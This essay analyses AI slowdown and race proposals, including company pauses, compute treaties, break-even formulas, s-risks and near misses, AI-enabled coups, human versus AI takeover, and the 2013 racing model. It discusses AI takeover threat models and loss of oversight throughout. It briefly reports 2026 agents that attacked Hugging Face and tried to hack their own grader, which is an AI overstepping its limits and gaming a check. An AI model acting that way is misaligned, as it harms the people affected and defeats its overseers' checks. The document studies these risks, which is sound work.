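The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic maintains it throughout the period of rapid progress. Postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the postponement, which happens only once, whereas a waiting period would apply to each new model.

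Despite these figures, the six weeks could be useful. If Anthropic improves its security and alignment as planned, the next model could be safer and harder to steal, even though dangerous capabilities would arrive almost as soon. Lifland's model of AI progress doesn't measure how much safer the next model could be.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI wants these limits because it thinks even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains. The limits could rise as people become more confident in safety measures and as human abilities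 grow.

OpenAI also wants developers to show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. To pass the first, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the models, which has become harder as the models have improved.

It suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is about 10, and a lower figure means better prediction. Perplexity is easy to calculate, and a common measure would help companies tell whether they were all slowing down. But a model can also become more dangerous through later training or better tools without predicting text any better. OpenAI accepts that developers would need other evaluations too. Amodei welcomed the idea as a step toward a common measure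 of capability.

OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future. This commitment is stronger than a promise to delay, because it allows for never launching. However, Diario TI notes that OpenAI relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role. In practice, the companies would decide whether they had kept the commitment.

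Altman said in September that pacing doesn't mean stopping and that no amount of competitive pressure on America should justify recklessness, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* (2026). OpenAI now writes an explicit safety argument before any large training run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman said older company policies had focused on finished models and paid too little attention to what happens during development.

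### Why a short lead may not be enough

The AI Futures Project supports several of Amodei's principles but thinks his plan would provide far too little time. Lifland reads him as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small, though Amodei never says so outright. Lifland believes reducing them that much would take many years. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, he concludes that an international agreement will probably be necessary.

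By a rough calculation, safety work would have to remove about 86 per cent of the remaining risk each year to bring a 20 per cent risk down to 1 per cent in a year and a half, but only 26 per cent a year to do so over ten years. The extra year or two Amodei hopes for would therefore be enough only if safety work progressed very fast, while Lifland's plan could succeed with much slower progress if the slowdown lasted.

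Lifland would have the United States act in this order:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. Resume development only if the negotiations fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race whatever happens. The United States should then go as slowly as it can without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

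The fallback is close to Amodei's position, since it also means using the lead and trying to lengthen it. Amodei would start there and considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland wants a pause before talks begin. China could use a pause to catch up, which would leave the United States with less of a lead to use if the talks failed. Lifland's order therefore makes most sense if the lead is too short to solve alignment anyway, since losing part of it would then matter little.

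They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block models that become more capable without matching improvements in safety. He would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency, and his essay doesn't propose specific values. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. A cap would also restrict harmless research, but officials can measure computing power far more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe enough. Lifland still wants governments to have the power to block particular models, though he thinks this will unavoidably involve contested judgements because nobody can assess the risks well.

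### What a treaty would have to check

People proposed shared limits well before the recent essays. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an agreed limit on how much frontier AI could improve each year and an international inspectorate modelled on the one for nuclear energy. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed that when a developer finds dangerous capabilities in a model, it and the other developers should pause some of their work until adequate safeguards are in place. In June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief researcher again called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026).

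One of the deals Lifland suggests is much stricter. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe.

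The scheme relies on counting chips. Countries would put any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could check its use. They would also track new chips from the factory onward. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 calculations a second, so 16 of them running at full capacity would take about two years to reach the limit. To train a much larger model in secret, a country would need to hide a much larger cluster.

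Better algorithms would weaken these limits, because developers could build a more capable model with the same number of calculations. The coalition would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban would be hard to enforce because a few researchers with a new idea are much easier to hide than a data centre, so inspectors would have to depend more on interviews and whistleblowers.

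If a country broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its AI facilities. Without such a threat, a country determined to cheat might have little to lose. But a false accusation could then lead to war, so reliable inspections would matter to honest countries too. Scher and colleagues think their proposal could work technically if countries adopted it now, but they admit that the political will doesn't yet exist.

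### Matching the plan to political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes what people could do depending on how seriously governments and companies take the danger.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | about 10 years |
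| B | The US government, which makes a longer lead a top security priority | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company, with little government help | 2–9 months |
| D | A few dozen people at most inside the leading company | little or none |

Under Plan D, the concerned employees would have only about 3 per cent of the company's computing power and would have to choose the measures that reduce the danger most for the fewest resources.

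Anthropic's six-week delay fits Plan C, since one company is giving up part of its own lead. Amodei's proposed law and export controls would bring the United States closer to Plan B. The MIRI treaty is a strict version of Plan A. So a person can consistently think the treaty would be best and still want Anthropic to use its six weeks well.

Greenblatt's scheme also shows a weakness in asking which plan is best, because a company can't choose a ten-year agreement by itself. If it acts as if one were coming, it may waste the few months it has. But political will can change. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Tools for checking compliance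 take time to build, so working on them now could make a stronger plan possible later, even if nobody will accept one yet.

### Cheating and unverifiable pauses

A slowdown fails if participants secretly continue development. Companies already can't be sure what their rivals are doing. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September came at a "real competitive cost".

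Anthropic's delay shows how hard it is to verify a voluntary pause. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic used such a public promise as cover for racing. A third points out that Anthropic has moved researchers to safety work, which is a real sacrifice. This is good evidence that the company is putting more effort into safety, but it doesn't show that it would otherwise have started training in November.

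Embedded evaluators could settle such questions by looking at the training schedule. Anthropic already works with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. But an evaluator's access doesn't automatically let rivals or the public check a pause. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, says METR reported that Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled in a year, while the company withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

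It's harder to check what a foreign government does. Counting chips would help, and a government that cheated would also have to work without the open exchange of ideas and staff that speeds up research elsewhere. In the example at the start of this section, cheating had to succeed more than a third of the time before the agreement became worse than using up the lead. That threshold depends on the agreement making launch far safer. If ten years of work cut the risk only from 30 to 20 per cent, the agreement would lose its advantage once the chance of successful cheating passed about 15 per cent.

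### Who controls the slowdown

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who complains that Amodei wants to align AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam thinks the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. A captured agency might approve a favoured company's models and block everyone else's.

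Amodei would require a defined administrative process so that regulators couldn't make arbitrary or secret decisions. This would reduce the danger of such decisions but not remove it, especially if much of the evidence about a model is itself secret. Lifland accepts that government control has many huge problems but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's safety against their own profits. Altman names concentrated power as one of the two great dangers of AI, alongside loss of control. A slowdown might lower the chance of a company or country gaining such power through AI while giving some of it to whoever runs the slowdown. An international body with the right to inspect and attack would raise the same problem on a larger scale.

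Another complaint, reported in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), is that regulation backed by OpenAI and Anthropic could make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up. Amodei replies that his rules would cover only frontier companies. But a small firm that caught up would then have to pay for tests, audits and lawyers that its larger rivals could afford more easily.

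Even without those costs, a slowdown tends to preserve the existing order, because the leader stays in front if everyone slows down equally. Amodei presents this as a benefit when he says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. It probably is one, since leaders are more likely to accept a slowdown that lets them keep their position, but it also gives outsiders good reason to examine the details.

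Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race. Anthropic's lobbying has added to such doubts. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says the company is lobbying for minimal oversight. Diario TI also cites a draft Anthropic bill that became public in October and would have overridden state laws. In the November essay, by contrast, Amodei says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. This conflict is a reason to judge Anthropic by the bills it supports as well as by its chief executive's essays, but it doesn't make the argument for a waiting period any better or worse.

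### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI, but not to slow it. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Amodei praised the reporting channel in his second essay.

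A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. It doesn't limit what either country may train or include the inspections a slowdown would need. Lifland, writing on 1 December, still thought the United States would have to try very hard to negotiate a deal.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in an agreed slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times dismissed the essay as an attempt to hold China back. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that coordination among democracies is too narrow for risks on the scale Amodei describes. It calls for a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in capability,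 and for a body with wider legitimacy that could restrict the most dangerous systems.

Export controls may lengthen the American lead, but they also make an agreement to slow down harder to reach, because they give Beijing a reason to see any proposed slowdown as a way to keep China behind. The controls could still be useful in negotiations if the United States offered to relax them in return for inspections. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking coordination with China, so his plan would require China to accept limits on its AI without getting the chips it wants.

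## Whether a failed launch is worse than a rival's success

How much a company should risk to stay ahead depends on how bad a failed launch would be and how bad a rival's success would be. The break-even formula gives every catastrophe a value of 0, whether it kills everyone or leaves them alive with no say in their future. It also gives the company's own success a value of 1, even if somebody then uses the system to seize power. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the research organisation Forethought argues that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless. If they vary more than that, two launches with the same chance of catastrophe can differ greatly in value.

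### Extinction and survival without control

Extinction would harm everyone alive, including the rival's citizens and the company's own staff, and nobody could reverse it. It would be even worse for anyone who also counts the loss of future generations.

An AI that escaped control might not kill everyone. People might live for a long time, even comfortably, while the AI made every important decision. This would still be an existential catastrophe if people could never regain control. Someone who counts only people now alive may think this outcome far better than extinction, but it may seem little different to someone who cares mainly about humanity's potential.

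Christiano thinks there is a good chance that people would survive. In the discussion below Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he argues that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, and that AI may well do the same. That might be enough, because a superintelligence could keep humanity alive with a tiny fraction of its resources. A trillionth of the Sun's output, for example, is about 20 times the power people use today.

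Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. Many could die in a conflict over control, or several AIs might fail to cooperate to spare them. Keeping people alive might also take more resources than expected, and an AI could even be spiteful. He thinks letting AI take over would probably be a mistake even if it didn't kill billions.

Soares replies that many possible forms of slight kindness would be bad for people. For example, an AI might spend a trillionth of its resources on granting wishes, and perhaps only the most careful people would make wishes that left them alive and well. Another participant expects that an AI that reflected on kindness might extend it to every mind that could exist, which would leave almost none for people who actually exist.

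These examples show that a slightly kind AI would have to care about the right thing for its kindness to protect people, though they don't show that it would kill them. The fragility of value is therefore still a problem, but on a smaller scale. Christiano's argument works better against the narrower claim that an AI would kill everyone because it didn't care about them at all.

If many failures leave people alive, an early launch looks slightly better. In the earlier example with e = 0.5, delay cut the company's risk from 30 to 10 per cent, the rival's risk was 40 per cent, and the break-even chance of being overtaken was 0.33. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all failures leave people alive in a world half as good as a success. The average failure is then worth 0.25 instead of 0, and the break-even chance falls to 0.29 because delay prevents a smaller harm. One participant in the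 discussion worries that people who hear that a misaligned AI might well give them a long and happy life may prefer that gamble to keeping AI on hold indefinitely.

### Near misses

An AI that cared about people in the wrong way could also keep them alive in conditions they would hate. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) describe suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. They consider these risks comparable to extinction in severity and probability. Such suffering could come from a near miss, in which a system has almost the intended values but its errors produce something worse than extinction.

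In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik compares a near miss, meaning an AI with roughly human values, with an AI built only to make paperclips. The paperclip maker would not create minds for their own sake, but the near miss might fill the universe with creatures like us. If it were mistaken about what is good for them, it would repeat that mistake on a vast scale.

Tomasik gives two examples. In SignFlip, an AI has a function that scores every possible future exactly as humanity would, but a small error puts a minus sign in front of it, so the AI works to bring about the future people would consider worst. The more accurately its designers described human values, the worse the result. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask for as many happy creatures as possible, but the AI slightly misunderstands what makes a mind happy and creates vast numbers with severe mental illness.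 Tomasik expects far less intense suffering here because the AI isn't aiming for it, though he still finds the prospect terrifying.

Reversed values are especially worrying for people who mainly want to prevent suffering. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain about a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that opposed suffering could remove only that millionth, but an AI with reversed values could create all the rest. On this calculation, which he calls simplistic, giving an AI a concern for suffering would do more harm than good if the chance of a reversal were above about one in a million.

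In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky uses "hyperexistential" for outcomes worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He wants developers to keep their designs far from any that could cause such an outcome. An AI that knows exactly what people value also knows what they dread most. He worries about errors like SignFlip and also about blackmail. If someone could extort such an AI, the most effective threat would be to bring about whatever people dread most.

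As a possible safeguard, the designers could give the AI a decoy by telling it that the worst possible event is something harmless, such as a particular string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. If the sign of its utility function flipped, the AI would then cover the universe with that paper instead of tormenting anyone. Yudkowsky thinks the simple version would fail because the AI would realise that nobody would produce the paper unless its own values mentioned it, and so would leave the decoy out of its successors.

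Yudkowsky prefers an early AI that does limited tasks and never contains a full description of human values. If it learns from labelled examples, people could label both death and fates worse than death as "bad". The AI might still destroy the world, but it wouldn't have the information to identify a worse outcome. He thinks it is feasible to keep an AI away from those worse outcomes because most simple goals would lead it to kill people, and very few would lead it to keep them in torment.

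He also warns that an AI with only some human values would ruin the future. His advice is consistent with that warning only if the AI isn't left to shape the future by itself. A company that takes this seriously would use a delay to restrict its system's aims, rather than try to teach it everything people care about and risk getting something slightly wrong.

Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse than other failures overall. A paperclip-making AI might simulate creatures in agony because the results were useful, and it would have no reason to avoid doing so. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might at least know enough about human values to prevent torture. Other near-miss systems might misunderstand consciousness and create few conscious beings. He thinks cases like SignFlip could be bad enough to outweigh all this even if they are very unlikely, but he has no firm opinion.

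### The reversed sign of 2019

A sign reversal has happened once in a real AI system, on a very small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training a language model to continue passages of fiction in a positive, happy tone. The training rewarded the model based on human ratings and penalised it for drifting too far from natural language. While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent but became as unpleasant as possible.

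The researchers told their raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when continuing an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after it finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to stop a training run, as Toyota's factory workers can stop a production line.

The bug shows that an error can turn information about what people want into a guide to what they don't want, and that skilled engineers can miss it for an entire training run. But it is very weak evidence about superintelligence. The model had learned how people rated a few lines of fiction, not everything they value. It could only write text, and it couldn't stop the researchers from discarding it.

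In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion of the incident, one participant puts the chance of a similar catastrophe at under one in a million. He is considering an AI that starts out knowing nothing and learns from a reversed objective, and he thinks people would notice the problem and turn the AI off before it could kill them. After hearing this argument, another participant lowered their estimate from about 1 in 3,000 to roughly 1 in 30,000, but wouldn't go lower because "it's already happened at least once" at a major AI company.

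The lowest estimate doesn't fit current practice well, because a language model learns a great deal from human writing before any reversed reward could affect it. The same participant accepts that a sign error would be more plausible if engineers gave a written goal to an already very capable AI that took it literally, but he seriously doubts that developers will build AI this way. None of these estimates comes from data, and a near miss can happen without a reversed sign, so the estimates don't put an upper limit on the overall chance of a near miss.

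### How near misses change the break-even point

According to Tomasik, the risk of a near miss rises and then falls as alignment research progresses. Near misses would hardly ever happen if nobody did any alignment research, because AI would have nothing like human values, and they wouldn't happen if the research succeeded completely. More research, including research done during a delay, could therefore increase or reduce the risk, depending on how far the work has already got.

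Adding near misses to the break-even example shows both possibilities. The numbers are again illustrative. Let a share n of all failures be near misses, each worth −10, while other failures are still worth 0. If n = 0.05 for every launch, the average failure is worth 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5. The launches are then worth:

- 0.70 + 0.30 × (−0.5) = 0.55 if the company launches now
- 0.90 + 0.10 × (−0.5) = 0.85 if the company launches after the delay
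- 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × (−0.5) = 0.10 if the rival launches first

The break-even chance of being overtaken is the gain from delay divided by the loss from being overtaken:

q* = (0.85 − 0.55) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.40

Counting near misses raises the figure from 0.33 to 0.40. This makes delay easier to justify, because delay cuts the chance of a near miss from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent and also makes other failures less likely.

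Now suppose that the extra alignment work makes the company's remaining failures more likely to be near misses, so that n rises to 0.15 for its delayed launch only. An average failure of that launch is worth −1.5, and the launch is worth 0.90 + 0.10 × (−1.5) = 0.75. The break-even chance becomes

q* = (0.75 − 0.55) / (0.75 − 0.10) = 0.31

Including near misses makes delay slightly harder to justify. Delay still makes failure much less likely, but the chance of a near miss stays at 1.5 per cent. The rival's launch also has a 2 per cent chance of a near miss, so being overtaken is worse than before. If n rose to 0.35, a delayed launch would be worth no more than an immediate one, and the company would have no reason to wait even without a rival.

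How bad a near miss is matters a great deal too:

| Value of a near miss | q* if n stays at 0.05 | q* if n rises to 0.15 for the delayed launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −10 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| −100 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| −1,000 | 0.65 | 0.04 |

If n stays constant, the break-even chance approaches 0.67 as near misses get worse, the same figure as in the original example with e = 0, where the rival's success was no worse than the company's own. The rival's intentions stop mattering because the choice depends almost entirely on who is less likely to fail. In the right-hand column, delay loses nearly all its value because it doesn't make a near miss less likely. At −1,000, every launch in the example is worse than certain extinction, so anyone who believed these numbers should want nobody to launch.

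If the rival did not try to give its system human values, its failures might include almost no near misses. With n = 0 for the rival and 0.05 for the company, the break-even chance is 0.55. Someone who fears near misses above all may therefore have less to fear from a rival that ignores alignment than from one that nearly succeeds at it, if both are equally likely to fail.

A 5 per cent share is far higher than the forum's estimates for a reversed sign. If a near miss had a one-in-a-million chance and a value of −10, it would lower the value of a launch by 0.00001. At that probability, a near miss would need a value of about −100,000 to lower the launch's value by 0.1. Forum participants disagree about whether to act on such tiny probabilities of enormous harm. One compares doing so to paying a mugger who claims to be God and threatens to torture a vast number of people.

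### Permanent rule by a rival

A rival's success would leave people alive, and some might do well. The rival's leaders and their favourites would gain most, while those they distrust could lose their freedom or their lives. The harm to everyone else would depend largely on how long the rival's dominance lasted.

Past tyrannies have ended because rulers died, their officials and soldiers turned against them, or foreign powers defeated them. Superintelligence could stop any of these from ending a tyranny. AI systems could enforce a ruler's wishes after his death, do the work of the officials and soldiers who might have rebelled, and stop any other country from catching up. The result could be lock-in, a state of affairs that is practically impossible to reverse.

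For someone who cares mainly about the distant future, e therefore depends mostly on the chance of lock-in. Unlike extinction, a dictatorship can end. If it fell after two centuries, it would have been terrible for the people who lived under it, but humanity would lose little of its potential. If a rival's rule would be as bad as extinction while it lasted, but had a 40 per cent chance of ending early and giving way to a good future, e would be about 0.6. Someone who counts only people now alive has less reason to care about lock-in, because a tyranny that outlasts those people is equally bad for them whether or not it eventually ends.

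In the discussion of Bostrom's paper on launch timing, one critic says the paper leaves out a possibility worse than death: the powerful might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. Another commenter answers that rulers would no longer need servants once machines did all the work. He thinks most powerful people are selfish rather than cruel, and would share their abundance if they had to give up almost nothing to do it. The critic replies that the powerful want to feel superior to others, and that no amount of material wealth would change this. History has examples of both kinds of ruler, but none of them had a superintelligence, so it is hard to say which kind would be more common.

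### Seized power on the company's own side

The same danger exists at home. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy, because a coup would no longer need the help of many people who could refuse. Leaders might deploy AI that is openly loyal to them, somebody might build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust, or a few people might keep the strongest capabilities to themselves. A company that launched the first superintelligence, or a government that controlled that company, would be well placed to do any of these things.

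The company's own success is then worth less than 1 on average. Suppose that success has a 50 per cent chance of leading to permanent rule by a small group, which would be as bad as the rival's success in the example. The company's success is then worth 0.75. Launching now is worth 0.525, the delayed launch 0.675 and the rival's launch still 0.30, so the break-even chance of being overtaken rises from 0.33 to 0.40. A company that admits that it or its government might abuse power should be more willing to wait. It could also use the delay to let outsiders look for secret loyalties and to give more people control over the system.

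A launch could go wrong even if nobody seized power. A forum post, *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, introduces a paper arguing that AI aligned with today's flawed values could lock in our moral mistakes. Factory farming, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* mentions as a present source of suffering, might be one such mistake. If a careful company and its rival would both make factory farming permanent, that prospect lowers the value of either's success and gives neither a reason to hurry.

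### When a rival's success is worse than extinction

The enmity e is above 1 only if a rival's success would be worse than everyone dying. Cruelty during a conquest wouldn't normally be enough, since the survivors could still have a future worth having. The rival would have to impose vast suffering for a very long time, either on purpose or through indifference. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that some s-risks could be intentional, as the systematic cruelty of past dictators was.

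Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, gives several reasons to take this possibility seriously. People who seize power are more likely than average to be callous or self-obsessed, and some are vengeful or sadistic. An AI with strange aims would have little reason to hurt people just to make them suffer. A human ruler might also mishandle threats and other dangers that a superintelligence would understand, although Davidson notes that one who followed an AI's advice could do equally well. However, a ruler with total power and unlimited wealth would have fewer reasons to mistreat people.

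He also expects AI to have better values than most humans, because developers reward it for being kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded selfishness. A takeover would show that alignment had failed in some way, but he thinks it would mainly be evidence that the AI wouldn't accept human control, and weaker evidence about whether its other values were good. Overall, he leans toward thinking an AI takeover would be less bad, though he calls his paper a rough research note and isn't confident in its conclusions.

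Davidson based much of this on the polite chatbots of early 2025. He warned that later systems would get more of their training from automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, and that such AI might do something nearly worthless with the future. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and tried to hack their own grader in 2026 fit that warning better than they fit his optimism. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a commenter who used to work at the Center on Long-Term Risk recalls that he and others had considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average.

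Even if Davidson is right, e need not be above 1. A human takeover could be worse than an AI takeover, but no worse than extinction, if the AI would do a fair amount of good. A rival government could also launch a superintelligence successfully without letting one person rule forever.

Suppose someone still sets e at 1.5, which makes the rival's success worth −0.5. In the original example, without near misses, the break-even chance of being overtaken falls to 0.17. It also becomes much too easy to justify launching first when the rival is otherwise certain to win. At e = 0.5, a company in that position needed at least a 30 per cent chance of success. At e = 1.5, it needs none, because even a launch certain to kill everyone is worth 0, while the rival's launch is worth −0.3. This view means choosing death for billions of people, including the rival's own citizens, many of whom would presumably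 rather live under its rule.

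## How racing changes the danger

The break-even formula treats the risk of each launch as fixed, but in a race those risks depend partly on what the developers expect of each other. A company that fears being overtaken may skip some safety tests, and its rival may respond by skipping more. Both launches are then more dangerous than either company wanted.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

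Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a short model with these rules:

- There are n teams competing to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

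A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, as in the break-even formula.

μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 0.1, the weakest team can beat the strongest by being slightly less careful. If μ is 10, skill usually decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

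- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the team gains εse/μ.
- In the cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes more likely by ε. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium, the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

When μ = 1 and e = 1, two competing teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. Each team now wins less often, so it less often faces the risk it adds, but lowering its safety level improves its chances of winning as much as before. Lower enmity reduces the danger, and at e = 0.5 the race between two teams is completely safe.

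A team without rivals would choose total safety, so competition causes all the danger in this model. This result follows from the assumption that any team can make its AI perfectly safe by accepting a lower score. A company with a partially aligned superintelligence may not have this option. If it doesn't, racing adds to a risk that would exist anyway.

### Why information can hurt

Now suppose that every team knows every capability. Let Δ be the top team's lead over the runner-up. If the top team chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the top team win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to overtake if

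s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The top team can therefore choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, again up to a maximum of 1. If its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent, while if the top teams are tied, safety is 0 and disaster is certain.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, x. Such a team chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. The table applies their formulas to four races.

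| Race | Chance of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows only its own capability | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the top row, teams that know nothing stay completely safe because a small cut in safety would rarely change who wins. When capabilities are public, the top team takes risks to stay ahead if its lead is less than 1, which happens three times out of four. Larger leads can't make up for this, because a team can't be more than completely safe.

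More information can make the race safer. In the third row, making all capabilities public is safer than letting each team know only its own. Suppose the teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. If the stronger team can't see its rival's capability, it knows only that it is fairly weak itself, and it chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it can see the rival's capability, it knows that its lead of 0.5 is large enough to allow total safety.

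Adding teams is sometimes harmless too. If the teams know nothing, the race stays safe as long as e times the number of teams is no greater than μ, so with μ = 5 and e = 1, up to five teams can race without danger. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 to 1.3 per cent when μ = 5, but raises it from 56 to 72 per cent when μ = 1.

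### What the 2013 model leaves out

The model is deliberately simple, and it omits several things that could change the result:

- **Agreements.** Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to be more careful, but no team in the model can make such a promise.
- **Repeated moves.** Each team chooses its safety level once. It can't slow down for a month and see whether its rival does the same.
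- **Shared safety research.** No team can give its rivals a method that makes everyone's AI safer.
- **Safety that improves performance.** Every precaution lowers a team's score. In practice, an AI that follows instructions more reliably may also be more useful.

Agreements, shared research and useful precautions would tend to make the race safer. If teams move repeatedly, the race could become safer or more dangerous, because they might learn to trust each other or keep matching each other's cuts to safety.

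Some of these remedies may also be hardest to get during a race, when people need them most. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and would encourage secrecy. It also cites a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries to build human-level general AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. In the 2013 model, every team dislikes disaster equally, so the model may understate the risk from a team that doesn't believe the danger is real.

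### Rivals close behind

Later models differ on whether a close race is the most dangerous kind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, two states learn about a risky technology over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a powerful version that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, or deploy a weaker, safer version.

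If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't deploy a risky version unless it catches up. A wide gap is then safer than a close race. But a very hostile laggard that is only slightly behind will cut corners, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. The danger falls if it catches up, since it then has a fair chance of winning without cutting corners. A race between hostile companies may therefore be more dangerous when one is slightly ahead than when they are level.

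In the same model, safety research can increase the total risk. If a breakthrough makes the most powerful version somewhat less dangerous, a state that would have avoided that version may now deploy it. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements always reduce the risk.

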